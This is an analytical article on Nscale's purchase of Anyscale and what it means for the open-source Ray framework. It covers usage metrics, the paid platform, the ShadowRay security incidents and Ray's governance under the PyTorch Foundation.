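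Growth rates have the same weakness. Nishihara and colleagues wrote that downloads had grown nearly tenfold in a year, but that doesn't mean ten times as many people or companies use Ray. Existing users could be running more automated tests, or one popular package could have added Ray to its requirements. Real use has probably still grown a lot, given how many post-training systems now run on Ray.

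The number of stars is closer to a count of people, because each GitHub account can star a project only once. But a star is just a bookmark. A student who stars Ray after reading about it counts the same as an engineer who runs it on 3,000 GPUs, and someone who uses it every day may never star it. The total also includes people who stopped using Ray years ago but never removed their stars.

Conference attendance figures are much smaller, but they count people who turned up. More than 2,000 attended the August 2026 event. Wang put attendance at the training sessions at well over 800, up from about 515 the year before, so the number of people interested enough to spend a day or two on training grew by at least 55%.

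### Which users pay Anyscale

Anyscale's marketing has not always made clear which Ray users are paying customers. A 2023 advertisement in the technology newsletter TLDR, *OpenAI, Uber, and Cohere all run on the same modern AI infrastructure*, opened with three famous Ray users, then invited readers to try Anyscale's paid platform. It never claimed that the three were customers. News coverage has also blurred the difference. Albergotti's 2024 headline about Melkote's appointment called Anyscale a "software provider for OpenAI", which is true of the free software but could suggest a paid contract.

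Nscale's announcement is more specific about customers. Two of the three listed there, Coinbase and Bedrock Robotics, have also talked about using Ray. Stanley's *How Torc hit 90% GPU utilization* lists Coinbase, Torc, Discord and the investment firm Cubist among the companies that described moving to Ray at a 2026 Anyscale event in New York. Vincent Gonguet of Bedrock said in August that the company uses Ray to sort camera, laser and position data from construction machines, often before anyone knows what task the machine was doing. Bedrock also tests its self-driving software in a simulator every night.

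The table separates evidence of using Ray from evidence of paying Anyscale:

| Company | What it has used Ray for | Sign that it pays Anyscale |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Torc Robotics | Data, training and simulation for trucks | Heide's talk places the cluster on Anyscale |
| Recursion | Drug research, including predicting protein structures | Its protein service runs on Anyscale |
| Coinbase | A move to Ray, described at an event | Nscale names it |
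| Bedrock Robotics | Processing sensor data and testing software | Nscale names it |
| Runway | Nscale gives no details | Nscale names it |
| Capital One | Loading data, training and tuning | None in its talk, which describes the free KubeRay |
| Microsoft AI | Pre-training and reinforcement learning | None in its report, which describes its own cluster controls |
| NVIDIA | Reinforcement learning for Nemotron | None in its reports, which describe Slurm |
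| Uber | Training, tuning and data processing | None in Li's statement |
| OpenAI | Training its largest models in 2022 | None in Brockman's quoted remarks |

Customers rarely publish their contracts, so some companies in the lower half may still pay for support, or for the platform in another department. But the pattern makes commercial sense, because Microsoft AI and NVIDIA have the engineers to run Ray themselves.

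The best-documented large users of Ray, such as Microsoft AI and NVIDIA, are good evidence that it works at scale, but there is no public sign that they would bring Nscale any revenue. The customers Nscale can name are mostly smaller companies building AI for a particular business, and neither Nscale nor Anyscale said in July how many there are.

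## What Anyscale sells on top of the free software

Companies smaller than Microsoft AI or NVIDIA often lack the engineers to run Ray themselves, or want their engineers to work on something else. Anyscale sells these companies a faster version of Ray, but much of what they pay for is the work of running it: renting machines, recovering from failures, controlling access and noticing waste.

### Running Ray without Anyscale

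Suppose a company labels new video every night on 20 nodes with eight GPUs each, at $3 per GPU-hour. The cluster costs $480 an hour. If the job finishes at 2 a.m. and nobody shuts the machines down until 9 a.m., the company pays $3,360 for idle machines. Ray has a free autoscaler, which adds nodes when work is waiting and removes idle ones, but someone has to set it up, choose its limits and give it permission to rent machines on the company's account.

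The team also has to prepare for failures. Losing the head node stops the whole job by default, so the team needs a way to restart it, preferably automatically. Engineers will later want to know what went wrong, but by then the cluster and its logs may be gone.

According to Ray's security guide, the software also doesn't control what different developers can do on the same cluster, so whoever runs the platform has to keep their applications apart. A company might give its research team and its customer-facing service separate clusters, but then it has more machines to start, stop and pay for.

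KubeRay automates much of this for teams that already use Kubernetes, but they still need people who understand Kubernetes, choose the settings and respond when something breaks.

### Whose machines the platform uses

The Anyscale Platform starts and stops clusters, controls access to them and collects their logs. It has two main versions. In the hosted version, Anyscale supplies the machines and manages everything, so a new team can start without its own cloud account. In the "bring your own cloud" version, Anyscale's software runs on machines in the customer's cloud account or data centre. Anyscale recommends the hosted version for first projects and the customer's own cloud for production.

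The second option matters most to companies with sensitive data, because the data can stay on machines they control. It also suits companies that have already reserved GPUs from a cloud provider at a discount. Customers on Amazon's cloud can use either ordinary virtual machines or Kubernetes, according to the product's AWS listing.

Anyscale charges customers for the computing time they use. New customers get $100 of credit, and larger ones can get a discount by committing to a certain amount of use. A customer using its own cloud account normally pays the cloud provider for the machines and Anyscale for the software. Anyscale's income therefore rises when existing customers run bigger jobs, even if it signs no new customers.

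Microsoft offers Anyscale's product as part of its Azure cloud and markets it on its own site (*Anyscale on Azure*). Anyscale (2026) announced on 2 June that the service had entered public preview, a trial stage before full release. It runs on Azure's Kubernetes service, and Azure also hosts the control plane, the software that manages the customer's clusters. The arrangement gives Anyscale access to Microsoft's customers and lets Microsoft rent out more machines.

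Google has a similar interest. Kim and Oakes announced a plan to combine Anyscale's paid version of Ray with Google's Kubernetes service.

### The paid version of Ray

Customers of the platform run the Anyscale Runtime, a proprietary version of Ray. Anyscale used to sell it as RayTurbo, and *Ray Summit 2025* (Wang and Zhu, 2025) presented it under the new name. The runtime accepts the same code as free Ray, so customers can move programs between the two without rewriting them.

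Anyscale lists several features that help long jobs survive failures. If a training job on 64 GPUs loses a node with eight, elastic training lets it continue on the other 56. Another restarts training at the exact example where it stopped. If a ten-hour pass through the data fails after nine hours, the job has about one hour left instead of ten, provided it saved the model just before the failure. For data processing, the runtime can resume a job even after losing the head node or the entire cluster.

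The runtime also has dashboards that show which step of a job is slow. Customers who turn on log collection can read a training job's logs for 30 days, so they don't have to keep an expensive cluster running to investigate a failure. An early version of a new reinforcement learning algorithm for RLlib is available on request.

Anyscale also says the runtime is faster. All the results below are its own, and all compare the runtime with open-source Ray:

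| Job | Anyscale's result |
| --- | --- |
| Running an image model over about 10 terabytes of data | 431 seconds, against 772 |
| Adding capacity for Llama-3-70B, a language model | 5.1 times faster |
| Starting a data job on one tebibyte (about 1.1 terabytes) of files | Up to 4.5 times faster |
| Serving a model under heavy traffic | 7 times as many queries a second |

The image test is the easiest to interpret, because Anyscale kept the cluster the same size and published the code. Anyscale rounded the result to "~2x faster", but the speedup was 1.79x. A customer with exactly this job could pay up to 79% more per machine-hour for the runtime and still spend no more in total. Jobs that gain less would break even at a smaller premium.

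The 4.5-fold result covers only the time before a job begins processing data. Anyscale measured it on about 8,200 files of 128 mebibytes each. If an hour-long job spends two minutes starting, cutting that to 27 seconds makes the whole job less than 3% shorter. Anyscale's Llama result likewise covers only how quickly a service can expand when traffic rises, not how quickly the model answers.

Free Ray is also getting faster. Kim and Oakes describe how Google and Anyscale engineers updated the free Ray Serve for language models and tested it on Google's cloud. Anyscale's serving figure may therefore overstate its runtime's advantage over the current free version.

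### Announcements at the August 2026 conference

Ray Summit took place about four weeks after Anyscale agreed to the sale. Wang's account of the event describes no major addition to the paid platform, and the new software was mostly free. Agentic API, for example, was first released there. It stores an AI agent's conversation history and runs the agent's tools between calls to the model, so developers don't each have to write their own code for this. An Anyscale engineer presented it with developers from three other companies.

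Engineers from Google and Anyscale also said that Ray programs can now reserve a whole group of connected Google TPUs or divide a large group into smaller ones. NVIDIA reported that its reinforcement learning was 13% faster on the same hardware when Ray actors that exchange a lot of data ran on closely connected GPUs.

The training sessions tested how well Anyscale could start and stop machines. It ran nearly 3,200 GPUs and more than 36,000 CPUs in 830 separate environments, then shut everything down and rebuilt it over lunch.

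The paid product has mostly changed through smaller releases. In May, Anyscale (2026) finished extending its task and actor dashboards to customers on the Kubernetes services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. In July, Anyscale (2026) added OpenAI's Codex to the coding agents that can use its "skills", add-ons for working with the platform.

### Why Ray ran code for anyone who could reach it

Security was for years one of the clearest differences between the free and paid versions. Ray's designers assumed that only trusted people could connect to a cluster, so free Ray didn't require a password. A company was supposed to protect its cluster with its own network controls, such as a firewall. If the company made a mistake, a stranger on the internet could use the cluster as freely as the company's engineers.

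In late 2023, security researchers reported five problems in Ray. Each received a CVE number, which identifies it in the public catalogue of software flaws. Anyscale fixed four but disputed the fifth, Ray's lack of authentication. Anyscale's *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023) argued that this was neither a vulnerability nor a bug, because Ray was meant to run code for anyone who could reach the cluster. Anyscale also feared that a password would create a "facade of security" and lead users to neglect their network controls. It still promised to add authentication as an extra layer of protection.

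The catalogue entry for the fifth problem, CVE-2023-48022, has a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. OSV's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023), a record in a vulnerability database that Google runs, still marked the problem as disputed in October 2026.

### The attacks of 2023 and 2024

In March 2024, Oligo Security's *ShadowRay* reported that criminals had compromised hundreds of exposed clusters, with signs of an attack as early as 5 September 2023. The victims included universities and medical and video analytics companies. Most of the clusters Oligo identified already contained software for mining cryptocurrency or for keeping remote control of the machines.

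Oligo also found passwords for live databases on the clusters, along with access keys for cloud accounts, OpenAI, Slack and the payment company Stripe. An attacker could have used these to copy customer records, spend the victim's money or alter its AI models. Records on the machines showed attackers copying encrypted passwords, but the presence of a Stripe key, for example, doesn't prove that anyone used it.

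Oligo estimated that the machines and computing power involved might be worth almost $1 billion, which is not an estimate of the victims' losses. At Oligo's top rental price for a GPU machine, $858,480 a year, $1 billion would rent about 1,165 machines for a year. Many victims probably had cheaper machines, and the attackers didn't necessarily control them for a full year.

The number of clusters open to attack is also unclear. Oligo reported thousands of exposed servers, while Censys' *Anyscale Ray Dashboard RCE vulnerability via API CVE-2023-48022* (2024) found 315 on 28 March. The two companies may have searched differently, and some owners may have secured their servers after Oligo's warning.

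Anyscale's *Update on Ray CVE-2023-48022* (2024) described the affected clusters as misconfigured and announced a free tool to check whether a cluster could be reached from outside. It said clusters hosted by Anyscale were unaffected because they already had authentication. Oligo also said its findings did not concern Anyscale's paid products.

### Was it a flaw?

Anyscale had a reasonable technical argument. Ray accepted commands by design, not because of a bug that a programmer could fix, and its documentation warned users to keep it on a protected network.

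Oligo based its case on how people used Ray. Many users were experts in AI, not security, and some popular setup templates made clusters easier to reach from outside. Oligo found that even an official guide to running Ray on Kubernetes encouraged a setting that made Ray's dashboard, its web control page, more widely accessible. Because the catalogue marked the problem as "disputed", many automatic security scanners ignored it, so some companies never got a warning.

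Ray worked as designed, as Anyscale said, but the design didn't suit many of its users. A warning in the documentation is weak protection when one wrong network setting gives strangers control of expensive machines. Anyscale also put authentication in its own product, which shows that it thought the extra layer was useful.

There is no direct evidence that Anyscale withheld authentication from free Ray to sell the paid product. Anyscale told users in 2023 that the feature was coming. According to Oligo, Anyscale considered the work complex and likely to break existing programs. Ray's later instructions support that concern, because every machine and program that connects to a cluster requiring authentication needs the right credentials.

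### The second wave

*ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) described a new campaign of attacks on Ray clusters, which Oligo had found in early November 2025 and which might have begun in September 2024. The attackers mined cryptocurrency on clusters across several continents and looked especially for NVIDIA GPUs. They limited their use of each machine to about 60% and hid their GPU use from Ray's dashboard. A language model appeared to have written some of their code. Rival groups broke into the same clusters and shut down one another's mining programs.

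An attack could be expensive for the victim. Lumelsky and Elbaz put the price of one A100, an NVIDIA chip that the attackers favoured, at $3 to $4 an hour. At that price, renting a node with eight of them for 30 days costs at least $17,280. If attackers used most of the node's capacity for mining, the victim would lose most of that money.

GitLab, a site for storing and sharing code, removed the attackers' account on 5 November. The attackers moved to GitHub by 10 November, and when GitHub removed their files on 17 November, they set up a replacement the same day.

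Lumelsky and Elbaz counted more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet. Only some were vulnerable or compromised, and others were honeypots, decoys that researchers set up to study attackers, so the number of victims was smaller. Exposure had probably grown a lot since the first investigation, but the report is inconsistent about how much. It compares the total with "the few thousand" seen in that investigation, but a caption calls the increase tenfold, which would mean about 20,000 earlier.

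### Authentication comes to free Ray

Anyscale announced authentication for free Ray three days after Oligo's second report. Anyscale's own services already had comparable protection, as Saglam (2025) acknowledged in *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray*. Under the new system, every node and user of a cluster must have a token, which is a long secret code, and Ray rejects any request without it. The feature came out in Ray 2.52 on 26 November 2025, almost exactly two years after Anyscale promised it.

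Users had to turn the feature on, so new clusters were open by default, although Saglam had said it would be "opt-out" at first, meaning on unless users disabled it. VulnCheck, a security company that can add entries to the CVE catalogue, filed a new entry about this on the day of the release and withdrew it six days later. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-34351* (2025), the report didn't identify a valid vulnerability under Ray's security model and conflicted with the 2023 entry.

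According to Ray's documentation from November 2026, version 2.59 turns on authentication by default for clusters that a program starts on its own machine. Version 2.61 extends this default to every cluster, though owners can disable authentication.

Everyone with the token has the same access, the token never expires, and Ray sends it unencrypted over ordinary connections. If an employee leaves with a copy, the team has to stop the cluster and restart it with a new token. Teams that start Ray on each machine themselves also have to copy the token to every machine, according to Ray's instructions for version 2.61. Anyscale's customers don't have to do this work. Teams that run free Ray on Kubernetes can now use Kubernetes permissions to control who may use a cluster, according to Ray's guide to that feature.

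Authentication also doesn't remove the need for updates. A separate flaw, in versions before 2.52, let a malicious web page or advertisement run commands on the computer of a developer using Ray. On 17 August 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its list of those that attackers are known to exploit. It gave federal civilian agencies three days to apply a fix that had been available for almost nine months. *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing* (Saglam, 2026) warned that old copies of Ray could remain in saved disk images and test machines. This kind of maintenance is one of the better reasons to pay for a managed service. For the bugs reported in 2023, Anyscale applied a fix for its paying customers, while other users had to upgrade.

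### Free improvements and the paid product

Authentication helped Ray's users but removed an advantage of the paid platform. Other paid features now have free equivalents too. Anyscale advertises updates that don't interrupt a running service, but its *Introducing KubeRay v1.5* describes a free way to do this. KubeRay can also create and distribute authentication tokens automatically.

| Job | Anyscale Platform | Free software |
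| --- | --- | --- |
| Controlling access | Anyscale manages authentication | Ray has tokens, and KubeRay can manage them |
| Updating a live service | Updates without downtime | KubeRay 1.5 replaces a service gradually |
| Resuming a data job | Recovery after losing a node or the whole cluster | Ray 2.54 adds checkpoints to Ray Data |
| Investigating an old job | Training logs kept for 30 days | KubeRay 1.7 has a History Server, still in beta |

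The free features may do less than the paid ones. NewReleases' *Ray-2.54.0* lists checkpoints for Ray Data, for example, but these may not handle all the failures that Anyscale's version does. Anyscale announced that the History Server had advanced to beta, a late test stage, and now worked with Ray's authentication. A team could still do more for free at the end of 2026 than two years earlier.

Anyscale can't easily stop this by keeping new features to itself, because the other companies that work on Ray, such as Google and NVIDIA, make their money from other products. If Ray runs better on Google's cloud, Google can rent out more machines whether or not the customer pays Anyscale. NVIDIA promotes using Ray Data to prepare data on its GPUs, which it says can cut processing costs by 80%. Even if the saving is smaller, NVIDIA benefits from selling the GPUs.

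If free Ray were hard to use, fewer developers would choose it, and Anyscale would have fewer potential customers. So Anyscale has to improve the free software enough to keep people using it, while still offering something extra that companies will pay for.

### The alternatives

For a company that already uses Kubernetes, the closest alternative to Anyscale is KubeRay on a large cloud. This makes sense because adding Ray takes less work than learning both systems at once. The software is free, and the company pays for its machines and its engineers' time. Capital One used this setup for its financial model.

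A company can also buy help from other vendors. Red Hat sells an AI edition of OpenShift, its commercial version of Kubernetes. Red Hat says version 3.0 of this edition uses KubeRay to isolate Ray clusters and control access to them by default. That covers much of the security work, so a company that already pays for OpenShift may see little reason to buy a second platform.

Databricks is a natural choice for companies that already keep and analyse their data there, because they don't have to move it to another platform. They can run Ray on the same machines as Spark, with Ray's head node on the machine that directs the Spark job and its workers on the others. Databricks is a better fit for companies that mainly use Spark and need Ray for some of their work than for those that mainly train large models. Companies can also use Databricks and Anyscale together. Wang and Zhu announced that Anyscale's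 tool for tracing which data produced a model connects to Unity Catalog, Databricks' system for keeping track of data.

Very large users may prefer to build their own platform, because the fee they would save could pay for a team of engineers. Spotify's platform runs on several of Google's Kubernetes clusters in different regions and keeps each team's work separate. Spotify uses about 12 million GPU-hours a year. Assuming a price of $3 an hour and a platform fee of 20% on top, the machines would cost $36 million and the fee would be $7.2 million, enough to employ 24 engineers at $300,000 each. For a company that used 1% as much, the fee would be $72,000, about a quarter of one engineer's cost.

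Anyscale's real fees may be very different, and a customer of Spotify's size would negotiate a discount. But the smaller company has a stronger reason to pay, because it would struggle to run a reliable platform with a quarter of an engineer. Anyscale's most successful customers may grow large enough to leave. The shared code makes leaving easier, though they would have to replace the dashboards, recovery features and support.

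### Anyscale's answer

In its July statement on the sale, Anyscale wrote that Ray's value as an industry standard depends on its being "fully open, neutral, and portable", and that this is why other companies invest in it. Anyscale can use those companies' improvements in its own product without paying for all the work. Portability also makes a first purchase from Anyscale less risky, because the customer can go back to free Ray.

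Anyscale reported that revenue grew by more than 70% from one quarter to the next, its strongest result yet, which suggests that the free improvements have not stopped customers from paying. But it gave no dollar amount, and a few large customers increasing their use could account for one very good quarter.

The sale would also let Anyscale offer customers Nscale's GPUs. Google, Microsoft and Amazon can make a similar offer, but a team that downloads Ray for free still has to find its own machines.

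## Who controls Ray now

Nscale will not own Ray after it buys Anyscale, but it will employ many of the people who write Ray and decide what goes into it. Control of an open-source project has several parts, and different organisations can hold them. For Ray, they divide like this:

| Kind of control | Who holds it | What changes when the sale closes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Copyright and licence | Contributors keep the copyright in their own code, and everyone may use all of it | Nscale owns Anyscale's share of the copyright, through Anyscale |
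| The Ray name | The Linux Foundation or its company LF Projects | Nothing |
| The right to accept changes | 68 committers, a six-person committee and three lead maintainers | The same people decide, but several of them have a new parent company |
| The payroll | Anyscale, along with other companies whose engineers work on Ray | Nscale pays Anyscale's engineers |

### What moved to the foundation in October 2025

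The Linux Foundation announced on 22 October 2025 that Anyscale was contributing Ray to the PyTorch Foundation, but did not list what Anyscale was handing over. Ray's *Governance*, the project's rules, gives some of the missing details. Ray became a "series" of LF Projects, a company the Linux Foundation uses to keep each project's legal affairs separate.

The PyTorch Foundation's charter, part of the Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Participation Agreement*, requires LF Projects or the Linux Foundation to hold the trademarks of every hosted project. So the Ray name should no longer belong to Anyscale, and Nscale can't get it by buying the company.

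Ray's rules don't require contributors to sign over their copyright to the project. Employers usually own what their engineers write at work, so Anyscale and Google each still own the copyright in their parts of the code.

All of them release their code under the Apache License 2.0. It lets anyone use, change and sell the code, even inside a closed product, as long as they keep the copyright notices and include a copy of the licence. A competitor such as CoreWeave could download Ray today, add its own scheduler and sell the result under another name without paying Anyscale or Nscale. Contributors can't take these rights back from people who follow the terms, so every version of Ray released so far will stay free.

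Posting on GitHub as robertnishihara, founder Nishihara told developers in *Ray joining PyTorch Foundation* that he didn't expect "day-to-day project development to change". He promised a technical charter and a more formal process for approving committers, the developers who can accept changes. An unsigned notice on Ray's forum went further, saying the move "ensures the project's long-term neutrality". The move does ensure this for the name and the licence, but much less so for the people who make the decisions.

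### What happened to Terraform

Terraform shows what can happen when one company controls a project, its name and the copyright permissions. Engineers use Terraform to set up cloud computers from written instructions. HashiCorp created it and released it as open source in 2014. The company required outside contributors to sign an agreement that let it release their code under other terms.

On 10 August 2023, HashiCorp announced that it would release future versions of its products under the Business Source License. Anyone could still read the code, but companies could no longer use new versions in products that competed with HashiCorp's own. Each version would become open source only after four years.

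The older versions stayed open source, so several of the affected companies made a fork, a copy of the code that they developed separately. They couldn't call it Terraform, so they named it OpenTofu. The Linux Foundation took it in in September 2023, and OpenTofu's first stable version came out in January 2024, five months after HashiCorp's announcement. Users then had to choose between two similar programs that were gradually diverging. OpenTofu's developers also had to write new features without copying HashiCorp's newer code. In April 2024, HashiCorp accused them of copying some of it, which they denied.

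Nscale couldn't do this to the official version of Ray without the Linux Foundation's consent. Ray's rules require the project to release its code under the Apache licence. The lead maintainers can approve exceptions, but only for another "open" licence. The Business Source License doesn't meet the usual definition of open source because it restricts competitors. Changing the rules requires votes within the project and the approval of LF Projects. The PyTorch Foundation's board can't change the licence either, because its charter excludes it from such decisions.

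But Nscale could still build a closed program from Ray's code and sell it under a different name, as Anyscale already does with its paid runtime. This is easier with Ray than it was with Terraform, whose original licence required anyone who changed and distributed an existing file to keep that file open. That is why HashiCorp needed its agreement with contributors. Ray's Apache licence has no such condition. Foundation hosting protects the official, free Ray from a licence change, but it doesn't guarantee that the free version will be the best one.

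### Who can accept a change

Anyone can propose a change to Ray's code, but a committer has to approve it before it goes in. Ray's *People*, a page from before the sale agreement, lists 68 committers. It doesn't give their employers, though at least one, Andrew Sy Kim, works at Google.

A technical steering committee above the committers oversees the project and approves proposals for major changes. It has six members: Robert Nishihara, Philipp Moritz, Ion Stoica, Edward Oakes, Richard Liaw and Stephanie Wang. Nishihara, Moritz and Stoica, who co-founded Anyscale, are also the lead maintainers and decide by majority vote when the committee can't reach a consensus.

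Oakes is a founding engineer at Anyscale, so at least four of the six members are Anyscale people. Many decisions need "greater than 67%" of the committee, which means five votes, since four of six is only 66.7%.

| Decision | Votes needed | What Anyscale's four members can do alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Settle a dispute | 2 of the 3 lead maintainers | Decide it |
| Remove a committer | 4 of 6 | Decide it |
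| Add a committer | 5 of 6 | Block it |
| Add or remove a committee member | 5 of 6, and 2 of the 3 lead maintainers | Block it |
| Remove a lead maintainer | 5 of 6 | Block it |
| Change the rules | 5 of 6, 2 of the 3 lead maintainers, and LF Projects | Block it |

Liaw and Wang have also worked at Anyscale. If either still does, Anyscale has the fifth vote and needs others' agreement only to change the rules.

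This is a lot of power for one company in a project that Anyscale says has to be neutral. Ray's rules don't limit how many seats people from the same employer can hold, whereas Kubernetes, another Linux Foundation project, allows at most two of its seven steering committee members to come from one company. The PyTorch Foundation can't easily intervene either, because the charter lets its board remove PyTorch's lead maintainer, by a four-fifths vote, but not Ray's.

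An innocent explanation for the concentration is that the people who created Ray know it best. The seats also belong to individuals, not their employers, so if Nishihara left after the sale to start another company, he would keep his vote and Nscale would lose whatever influence it had over him. Patience said one of the main things to watch after the deal is whether Ray's core maintainers stay. Their departure would hurt Nscale but could make Ray's committee more independent.

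In its statement on the sale, Anyscale said it would "seek to expand project governance" but gave no details. The committee can have up to seven members, so it has room for one more. Giving that seat to someone from Google, for example, would be a good sign but wouldn't change much, because Anyscale's four members would still have a majority and its founders would still settle disputes. Replacing two of the three lead maintainers with people from other companies would matter much more.

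### Who writes the code

There is no good public figure for how much of Ray Anyscale's employees write. Anyscale credits engineers from Google, NVIDIA, Microsoft, Red Hat and Alibaba, along with the wider community, with work in these areas over the past year:

- support for the latest GPUs and for Google's TPUs
- scheduling that accounts for how machines are connected
- data processing on GPUs
- running Ray on Kubernetes
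- the History Server

Anyscale also says that outside contributions are growing, but it gives no numbers and doesn't say which companies did which work. Even a count of changes would be hard to interpret, because correcting a spelling mistake and redesigning the scheduler can each count as one change.

The list does suggest a division of labour. Much of the outside contributors' work is on the parts of Ray that affect their own products, such as Google's chips and NVIDIA's GPUs. Anyscale's engineers do a lot of the work on Ray's core. For example, they fixed the control service after NVIDIA's slow startups and are redesigning Ray's scheduling for very large clusters.

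Anyscale probably writes most of Ray's core, though the evidence is indirect. If its engineers stopped working on Ray, other companies could probably keep their own parts running for some time, but they would find it harder to fix a scheduler fault that appears only at 10,000 nodes.

### What Nscale gets as a platinum member

Nscale plans to join the PyTorch Foundation as a platinum member, the highest level, which costs $350,000 a year with a two-year commitment. Members must also belong to the Linux Foundation, where silver membership costs a company at most $20,000 a year.

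A platinum member gets one vote on the foundation's governing board, one on its technical advisory council, and a representative on each subcommittee, such as finance and marketing. Gold members pay $150,000 and share one board seat for every three members. After the sale closes, the foundation would treat Nscale and Anyscale as a single member, so they couldn't each buy a vote.

The PyTorch Foundation's charter is more restrictive than its advertising, which describes membership as a way to "influence technical priorities, approaches, and code". Under the charter, the board approves budgets, runs marketing and protects the projects' names, but it can't set a project's rules for accepting code or choose its licence. The advisory council encourages projects to work together and recommends how the foundation should divide its resources among them.

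The council also has a seat for each project the foundation has admitted to it, filled by that project's technical committee. If Ray has a seat, Nscale could appoint one council member directly, and a committee made up mostly of Anyscale people could appoint another. Those would be only two votes, and the council doesn't decide what goes into Ray.

Membership is also open to Nscale's competitors. The charter forbids the board from excluding companies on unreasonable or discriminatory grounds, so CoreWeave or Nebius could buy the same seat for the same fee. Individuals can contribute code without being members. A member can leave on ten business days' notice, though it still owes any unpaid fees. Joining is therefore a weak guarantee of long-term support.

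The annual fee is about the cost of one experienced engineer. Nscale will get far more influence over Ray from paying Anyscale's engineers than from its seat at the foundation.

### Could Nscale bend Ray to its own machines?

The simplest way for Nscale to change Ray would be to give Ray's engineers other work. Suppose 60 of Anyscale's roughly 200 employees work mainly on free Ray, and Nscale moves 20 of them to its own inference service. Free Ray would lose a third of those engineers without a vote or a licence change. Users might notice only when bugs took longer to fix. The foundation has no rule against this, and such a rule would be strange, since no company has to keep paying people to write free software.

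Nscale could also keep more new features for the paid product. Anyscale already does this, and the sale wouldn't change its right to. The greater danger is that Ray's maintainers could reject a free feature because it competes with something they sell. If a Microsoft engineer offered a free version of one of Anyscale's recovery tools and the steering committee couldn't agree on it, two of Anyscale's founders could turn it down. There is no sign that they have rejected a feature for this reason. Free Ray has even recently gained authentication and checkpoints for data jobs, both of which overlap with features that Anyscale sells.

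Favouring Nscale's own hardware would be harder to spot. Anyscale says the two companies will "directly optimize Ray" for the latest chips and data-centre designs. It praises Nscale for being among the first to run large numbers of NVIDIA's GB300 NVL72 systems, racks of 72 connected GPUs. If Anyscale's team works on Nscale's racks every day, it will find and fix problems there first, even if nobody tells it to neglect other hardware.

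Much of that work would help Nscale's competitors too. The Next Web's *Nscale buys Anyscale for about $1.65bn to move up the AI stack* (2026) pointed out that the companies that rent out GPUs are all buying the same NVIDIA systems. A faster way to start a job on 72 connected GPUs would work just as well in a competitor's data centre with the same racks. Nscale would gain an advantage only from improvements that depend on something unusual about its own sites, such as their network or management software.

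Companies that don't use NVIDIA chips have more reason to worry. NVIDIA is both a supplier to Nscale and a shareholder in it, and according to Dina, it committed $2 billion of the more than $3 billion in convertible financing that Nscale agreed in September 2026. Nscale therefore has little reason to pay for work on Ray's support for Google's TPUs, which compete with NVIDIA's chips. But a bias towards NVIDIA would be difficult to prove, because most Ray users probably run it on NVIDIA GPUs, and even a neutral team would spend most of its time on them.

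Google can partly protect itself because it has engineers on the project and at least one committer. It can write the code for its TPUs and have Kim or another committer approve it. It would have trouble only if a change affected Ray's core and Anyscale's maintainers objected.

Anyscale calls portability "a requirement" and says it applies to any chip, while Nscale has promised customers a free choice of infrastructure. These promises cover where the software will run, but not how well. Ray could work on every major cloud and still get important fixes for Nscale's racks six months before it gets them for anyone else's.

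### How credible is a fork?

If Nscale treated other users badly, those users could copy Ray and develop it themselves, since the Apache licence allows this without anyone's permission. They would need a new name, but they could keep the same commands, so existing programs would need few changes at first.

They would also need engineers. A team of 20 at $300,000 each would cost $6 million a year. Most of Anyscale's customers couldn't afford that, but Google, Microsoft or NVIDIA could, and all three already have engineers who know parts of Ray. Smaller companies could then use the fork for free. The new team would still take time to learn the parts that Anyscale's engineers know best, and projects built on Ray, such as verl and OpenRLHF, might have to test every release against both Ray and the fork.

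The threat of a fork should restrain Nscale even if nobody carries it out. Patience argued that forcing customers onto Nscale's machines would alienate the developers who made Ray valuable. He also said other infrastructure companies might pull back from working with Anyscale once Nscale owned it. If Google and NVIDIA moved their engineers to a fork, Nscale would have to pay for work it now gets for free, and fewer developers would learn the version Anyscale sells.

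But a fork is a better defence against a sudden change than a slow one. HashiCorp gave its competitors a clear reason to act on the day it announced a new licence. If free Ray just improved a little more slowly each year, there might never be a day when leaving was obviously worth the trouble. The other companies could respond more easily by assigning more of their own engineers to Ray and asking for seats on its steering committee. Under the current rules, they would need the votes of at least two of Anyscale's founders to get those seats.

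## What Nscale expects to gain from the software

Nscale's main business is renting out GPUs, and Anyscale would give it software to sell as well. In its July announcement, Nscale said the purchase would widen its customer base and complete a single product that runs from the power supply to working AI services. Melkote, Anyscale's chief executive, added that companies building their own AI need software and hardware designed together. Nscale's earnings from the software would depend largely on how it charges for it.

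### Customers who don't run their own clusters

Nscale hopes to find customers in healthcare, e-commerce and robotics, where companies often need more than GPUs alone. It expects these customers to process images and documents, fine-tune language models on their own data, and run AI agents in-house.

Nscale was already adding software services before it agreed to buy Anyscale. In August 2025, according to the investment research firm Sacra, it launched one that fine-tunes customers' models without requiring them to manage any machines. Anyscale would bring a much broader product and customers who already pay for it.

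Suppose one of those customers spends $1 million a year on GPUs from another cloud and pays Anyscale a 20% fee on top. As Anyscale's owner, Nscale would collect the $200,000 without having to persuade the customer to switch clouds. It would get the $1 million only if the customer moved to its data centres, and it would then have to buy and power the GPUs. Many customers would have reasons to stay, such as a long contract or a large amount of data stored with their current cloud.

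Patience thought winning even a small share of the work that needs closely matched software and hardware would be a significant victory. He also said customers like Coinbase and Runway would give Nscale credibility outside its existing GPU business. That is reasonable, but neither company has said how many of Anyscale's customers it expects to move.

### One supplier instead of several

Payne, Nscale's chief executive, promised customers everything "in one place". The benefit is clearest when something breaks. If a training job stops, a cloud company may blame the software while the software company blames the network, and the customer has to work out who is right. A single supplier would have to fix the problem whichever was at fault.

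Nscale would benefit from the software because its prices would become harder to compare with those of other clouds. When two clouds rent out the same NVIDIA chip, a customer can choose the cheaper one. The Energy Mag's *Nscale Agrees to Buy Anyscale in Push Into AI Software* described the purchase as a way for Nscale to sell more services rather than compete mainly on the price and availability of GPUs. Customers also tend to stay with a platform once they depend on it. The technology publication BTW Media pointed out that customers build their access rules, data pipelines and recovery procedures around a platform, and have to test these again if they leave.

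But Patience doubted that the purchase would give Nscale a "defensible moat", a lasting advantage that competitors can't easily copy. The Anyscale Platform will continue to run on other clouds, so a customer could leave Nscale's data centres and keep using it. Nscale would still collect the software fee but lose the rent, which is five times as large in the example above.

### Putting the right workers in the same rack

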